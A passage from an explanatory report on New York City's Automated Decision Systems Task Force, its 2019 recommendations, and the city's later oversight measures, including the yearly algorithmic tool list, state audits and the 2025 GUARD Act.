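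Meanwhile, according to Richardson, the Task Force had spent the fall of 2018 and the following winter mainly on the definition. At the second public forum, on May 30, the chairs announced a checklist for deciding whether a tool was an ADS, but members told the audience that they had not reached consensus on it. Stoyanovich and Whittaker both attended, according to the transcript, *Public Engagement Forum* (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund called the statutory wording too limited rather than too broad. It preferred a definition that advocates had proposed the previous August, covering "any software, system, or process that aims to aid or replace human decision-making."

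### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that privacy and security mattered but objected to the city's using them as "blanket reasons" to share nothing. They argued that members could work out where to limit disclosure only if the city gave them basic facts about actual systems and named the specific concern in each case. Stoyanovich told The Verge that the city's privacy and security argument was an "excuse" and that there were ways to make the information available.

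She was largely right about privacy. Members did not need to see any resident's file to learn what a system was for, what kinds of data went into it and how an agency had tested it. Where they did need data, the city could have used the summaries or synthetic records she had been recommending. Koo asked in the letter whether Thamkittikasem had considered the methods the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics already used to remove identifying details. Kelly Jin, the head of that office, was one of Thamkittikasem's co-chairs.

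Her answer works less well for the other two concerns. If the police worry that describing a tool would help people evade it, or a vendor regards its method as a trade secret, artificial records will not help, because the description itself is sensitive. The city could have briefed members in confidence, since Local Law 49 provided for restricted meetings. But members might then have been unable to explain in public what their advice was based on, which is a problem for a body that is supposed to promote openness.

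The Task Force eventually dealt with the problem case by case. According to the final report, it developed procedures for legal review, obtained approvals and examined four examples from the city's transportation, police, education and fire departments. The police example matters most because the police had some of the strongest grounds for secrecy. If lawyers could clear something about a police system, then privacy and security did not justify a blanket refusal to discuss the city's systems. But the lawyers may have removed a good deal of information first, so the four reviews do not prove that the city's concerns were groundless.

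### The four examples and the power to demand more

The final report does not name the four systems, give the dates when members saw them or describe how much they learned. The reviews probably took place between May and November 2019, in the last third of the Task Force's 18 months. In mid-April, Thamkittikasem was still promising the examples from the transportation and education departments. When someone asked at the first public forum, on April 30, whether the report would include any real city systems, outside members referred in their answers to the continuing dispute over access.

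There is less evidence about the detail. Richardson writes that many agencies resisted cooperating "or only provided selective information about one system." That could mean that the Task Force learned about a single system, which would contradict the final report, or that each cooperating agency described one of its systems, which would fit the four examples. On either reading, the agencies chose what to show. Whittaker, who had sat through the whole process, told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that November that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information, so the four examples evidently did not satisfy her.

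Richardson thinks a legal power to demand information would have helped, and recommends that any similar body have the authority to obtain information about all existing systems, without special exemptions. The city made its first offer one day before the Council was due to question the chairs, which suggests that pressure made a difference. But that pressure did not let members choose the systems or set a deadline. With the power that Stoyanovich and Barocas asked for, members could at least have requested the school match by name and required an answer.

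The Brennan Center for Justice's experience suggests that the power would have needed strong enforcement. Its counsel, Ángel Díaz, told the Task Force that the center had requested records on predictive policing under the state's public records law. The police refused, then rejected the center's appeal. The center sued, and a little over a year later a judge ordered the police to produce many of the records. The police took almost another year to hand over some of those, and the center still did not fully understand how the system worked. A Task Force with the same kind of right to records could have spent its entire term in court trying to enforce it.

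The Council would also have had to address Local Law 49's exemptions for police operations and proprietary information, which an agency could have cited in response to a formal demand. Richardson's timeline lists no amendment to the law before the Task Force finished.

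## The 2019 report and what the city did afterwards

The Task Force began its final deliberations with more than 400 proposals from its own members, advocates, outside experts and the public. It cut them to eight broad recommendations that everyone could accept, and de Blasio released the report on November 19, 2019. The Task Force acknowledged that reaching consensus had sometimes meant choosing a general recommendation over a more specific one. According to a notice at the front of the report, the city did not necessarily endorse anything in it.

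### What the Task Force recommended

The report's main proposal was a new central office, which the Task Force called the "Organizational Structure." The office would write citywide policies on ADS, help agencies build and run their systems, train agency staff and explain ADS to the public. It would need its own money and experts, but its role would be mostly advisory. It would issue guidelines and recommend how to handle problems, leaving the remaining work to the agencies.

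Since the law's definition of an ADS might cover thousands of tools, the office would also draw up guidelines for ranking them. Each agency would use the guidelines to decide which of its systems to deal with first. The Task Force suggested factors to consider, including whether a system uses machine learning or personal information, how easily someone can explain it, what it saves, and how badly and for how long it could affect a person's liberty or finances. It did not weight these factors, and some could count either way. For example, an urgent need for a tool could be a reason to review it quickly or to let the agency go ahead without a review.

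Agencies would report to the office on their highest-priority systems "when possible given relevant legal and security considerations." A report might cover a system's purpose, the types of data and model it used, and the results of any tests. After a legal and security review, the office would publish the reports online.

The Task Force relied mainly on agencies' existing hotlines, hearings and appeals for people who wanted to question a decision. Agencies would learn to answer questions about ADS through these channels, and the office would add a single online portal for questions and comments. This might have done little for the students whom the high school match had wrongly rejected, because the Task Force did not recommend that agencies widen their grounds for appeal.

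Finally, agencies would assess their priority systems for disproportionate impact, using methods the office had developed. At a minimum, they would compare outcomes and errors between groups. A system that approves people for a housing benefit might approve one group less often than another, which is a difference in outcomes. Or it might approve both groups at the same rate but wrongly turn away more of the eligible people in one group, which is a difference in errors. If an agency found a problem, officials would meet promptly to plan how to reduce the harm. Agencies could bring in outside experts but would not have to, so an agency would often be the only one judging a system it relied on.

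### What the Task Force left open

The members kept the definition in Local Law 49 because they could not agree on another. They also disagreed about how much power the central office should have, including whether it should be able to enforce compliance, and about which powers the city could lawfully give it. The report does not name the members on either side, so it does not show what Stoyanovich's position was.

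Under the law, the Task Force had to consider whether the city could feasibly archive old systems and their data. It listed the difficulties of deciding which parts of a system to keep, in what form, for how long and at what cost, but did not say whether the city could overcome them. It recommended only an archive of old versions of the published reports and guidance on keeping data. This gap could matter to anyone who contests an old decision, because if the agency has since retrained its model without keeping the earlier version, nobody can rerun the case to see what went wrong.

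Most members agreed that companies could keep important facts about a system from the public by claiming that the information was proprietary, but they left what to put in contracts for later study.

### How the report compares with what Stoyanovich asked for

The table compares the report with the requests Stoyanovich made between 2018 and April 2019, some of them with Howe or Barocas. "Met" means only that the Task Force recommended what she asked for, since its recommendations were not binding.

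| What Stoyanovich asked for | Result | What the Task Force did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice based on real systems | Partly met | Reviewed four examples, which the report does not describe |
| Disclosure of how agencies collected and processed data, with known flaws | Partly met | Suggested that agencies report the types of data used |
| Summaries or synthetic data when records are private | Absent | Proposed neither |
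| Explanations for people without technical training | Met | Recommended plain language and public education |
| A standard label or questionnaire | Partly met | Listed kinds of information to report, but offered no form |
| Transparency from the start of a project | Partly met | Encouraged agencies to consult best practices early |
| A shared, controlled system for exchanging data | Absent | Recommended only best practices on data sharing |
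| Legal power to demand information | Absent | Reached no agreement on enforcement powers |

Of the changes Stoyanovich wanted, the report went furthest on explaining systems to the public. It did much less on data, which she considered the central issue. An agency could have followed every recommendation and still published nothing about whose records were missing from its data.

### Reactions

Stoyanovich made no known public comment when the report was released. That month, Whittaker complained of stonewalling, and the shadow report Richardson edited for AI Now also blamed the city's handling of the process.

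City Hall replied to the critics that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus." The members reached that consensus partly by leaving out what they disagreed about, so their agreement is not good evidence that the recommendations went far enough.

In her November 2020 testimony on the hiring bill, Stoyanovich urged the city to fund public education about data, algorithms and automated decisions. She noted that the Task Force had recommended something similar, but "we have not yet seen the City act on these recommendations," referring only to those on public education.

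Officials at the hearing said that the COVID-19 pandemic had slowed their work with the public. Stoyanovich answered that it didn't have to slow that work. The Center for Responsible AI, which she had co-founded at NYU, was running sessions with the Queens Public Library on hiring software, and she said they showed that people were interested and that online teaching could work. A university center running a few sessions on one subject had an easier job than a city government in a pandemic, but the sessions showed that the city could have made a start.

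### The algorithms officer

De Blasio had acted on the main recommendation at once, creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order in November 2019. The post was the closest the city came to the central office that the Task Force had proposed, and it gave the city someone to collect information from agencies, as Stoyanovich had wanted. But the post depended on the mayor. The Forum, a local newspaper, reported that in January 2022, under Mayor Eric Adams, another executive order created the Office of Technology and Innovation and made it responsible for overseeing AI.

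Agencies did start reporting their tools. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) dates the reporting requirement to about six years earlier, which would mean it began during the officer's tenure, before the Council's law on the subject took effect.

There is less evidence that anyone was managing the risks. The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited the city's oversight of AI from January 2019 to November 2022, which covers the officer's whole time under de Blasio. His auditors sampled agencies including the police, the Department of Education and the Administration for Children's Services, all of which had held seats on the Task Force. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), DiNapoli found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework."

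### The yearly public list

Stoyanovich has since said that nobody knows where governments use these systems. Local Law 35 of 2021 addresses that problem in New York City. According to the summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, each agency must report every year on the algorithmic tools it used, including each tool's name and purpose, the data it analyzes, the vendor's role and when the agency began using it. The city publishes the results. The law exempts information whose disclosure would break another law or endanger public safety.

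This is essentially the list that the Council dropped from Vacca's bill in 2017, and it has grown every year. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) counts 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. The increase could come from wider use, more thorough reporting or both.

One entry describes a model at the Administration for Children's Services, which investigates about 50,000 reports of child abuse and neglect a year. Its quality assurance team has time to review only about 3,000 of these investigations. The model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. It then ranks each investigation by its highest-risk child to help the team choose which ones to review. The team and the investigators do not see the scores.

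The agency disclosed that it trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on another 205,241, all from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022. The disclosure provides some of the data transparency that Stoyanovich asked for without revealing anything about a particular family.

The agency first used the model in May 2018, the month de Blasio announced the Task Force. When Stoyanovich and Barocas told the Council in April 2019 that the city had not identified a single system, the agency, which had a seat on the Task Force, had been using the model for almost a year. Officials may have needed a legal review before they could describe it, but the published entry supports Stoyanovich's view that the city could say something useful about a system without disclosing private records.

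The entry also leaves out much of what she wanted:

- It does not give the result of the test or compare errors between racial groups.
- It does not discuss the weakness of using substantiated allegations as a measure of abuse. Neighbors, teachers and police may report some families more readily than others, and a model trained on those records could learn the difference. Stoyanovich and Howe had made the same point about predictive policing.
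- It describes the inputs as records of a family's involvement with child welfare. City & State describes what appears to be the same tool as using geographic and demographic data. Both may be right, if the agency's records include those details, but a reader cannot tell from the entry.

In two of its other entries, for models that rank families already receiving services, the agency also reports making sure that no family appeared in both the training data and the test data. Without this step, a model can score well partly because it was trained on some of the same families. The entry for the abuse model doesn't mention the step, so an outsider can now ask the agency whether it was taken there too. Stoyanovich had hoped disclosure would make such specific questions possible.

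The list's completeness is harder to judge. Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools. One was the Department of Probation, whose scoring tool for young people had worried the Legal Aid Society in 2019. The department may have stopped using the tool, or it may not qualify. A tool qualifies only if it uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public. This definition is narrower than the one in Local Law 49 and probably leaves out the simple spreadsheet formulas that the Task Force's members had argued about.

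DiNapoli published a follow-up audit on August 27, 2026. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), he found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, partly because it relied on agencies to report their own. The city's technology office replied that its latest list documented a record number of tools and that it would build on this.

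The public has had some influence on the list. In the summer of 2025, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation held four sessions at branches of the Queens Public Library, each with 10 to 30 people. Afterwards, the office asked agencies for more detail about their data and vendors, and added questions about how often they used each tool and how much it did on its own. Though small, the sessions are the clearest evidence that the city has followed the Task Force's advice to involve the public.

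### The GUARD Act

Adams's administration published an AI Action Plan in October 2023, and Council members proposed a separate office to oversee the city's algorithms. Stoyanovich commented on both in NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation*. She said New York had been the first to start, and it pained her that "we're not very far along five or six years after we started."

Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez's bill for the office, *Int. No. 199*, originally called it the "office of algorithmic data integrity" (New York City Council). At a hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard presented the administration's objections, testifying that the bill might "unintentionally dismantle" the city's work on a process for assessing risks and the staffing it had set up for the yearly list (citymeetings.nyc, 2024). He also warned that the office would take over some of the Commission on Human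 Rights' power to investigate and enforce the law.

Gutiérrez said in a New York City Council statement (2025) that agencies could ignore the Action Plan because its guidance was voluntary. DiNapoli's follow-up audit supports this. He found that the city assessed the risks of AI tools on a "consultative or voluntary basis."

The Council passed Gutiérrez's bill by 48 votes to none on November 25, 2025, along with two others. Together they are known as the GUARD Act, short for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure. All three became law and appear in intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*:

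- **Local Law 188** creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. It is to assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, analyze tools already in use, take questions and complaints from the public, and order or carry out corrections, as summarized in New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024).
- **Local Law 193** requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI that affects the public. The sponsors said the standards would cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
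- **Local Law 195** requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before use.

On paper, these laws come closer to what Stoyanovich asked for than anything the city had done before. Assessing a system before use fits her demand for transparency by design, because an agency can still fix its data or refuse to buy the system. The MyCity chatbot is an example of why the timing matters. The city spent about $500,000 on the chatbot, which advised business owners to break the law, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani scrapped it after taking office in 2026. The power to correct a system goes beyond her six points.

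The public list may be less useful because it will cover only systems that the office has assessed before use. A tool that an agency adopted years ago, such as the child welfare model, might never appear on it, so New Yorkers would still need the list under Local Law 35 to find out about older systems. The laws' effect on data transparency will depend on the standards. If agencies have to document how they collected their data and the data's flaws, the standards would fill the largest gap in the 2019 report.

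There is no evidence yet that the GUARD Act works, because there is no sign that the office, which was due by June 2026, has begun work. In July, City & State reported that the city had budgeted $1.4 million for six employees but that the office did not yet seem to exist. At the end of August, it reported that City Hall had said the office was moving ahead but had announced nothing more about its work. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the office has opened or whether Stoyanovich has commented on the final laws.

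The problems the office is meant to solve remain. DiNapoli's August audit found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three 2023 recommendations. The city still had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about AI, though the Task Force had recommended an online portal for questions and comments seven years earlier. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city also had not finished writing procedures to ensure data quality or to monitor tools for accuracy and bias.

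Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report, now advises City Hall on AI. Mamdani's administration hired her as a senior adviser on technology in early 2026. Gutiérrez told City & State that her conversations with Richardson and the city's chief technology officer, Lisa Gelobter, had encouraged her, and that she thought the city was "in a better position" under the new administration.
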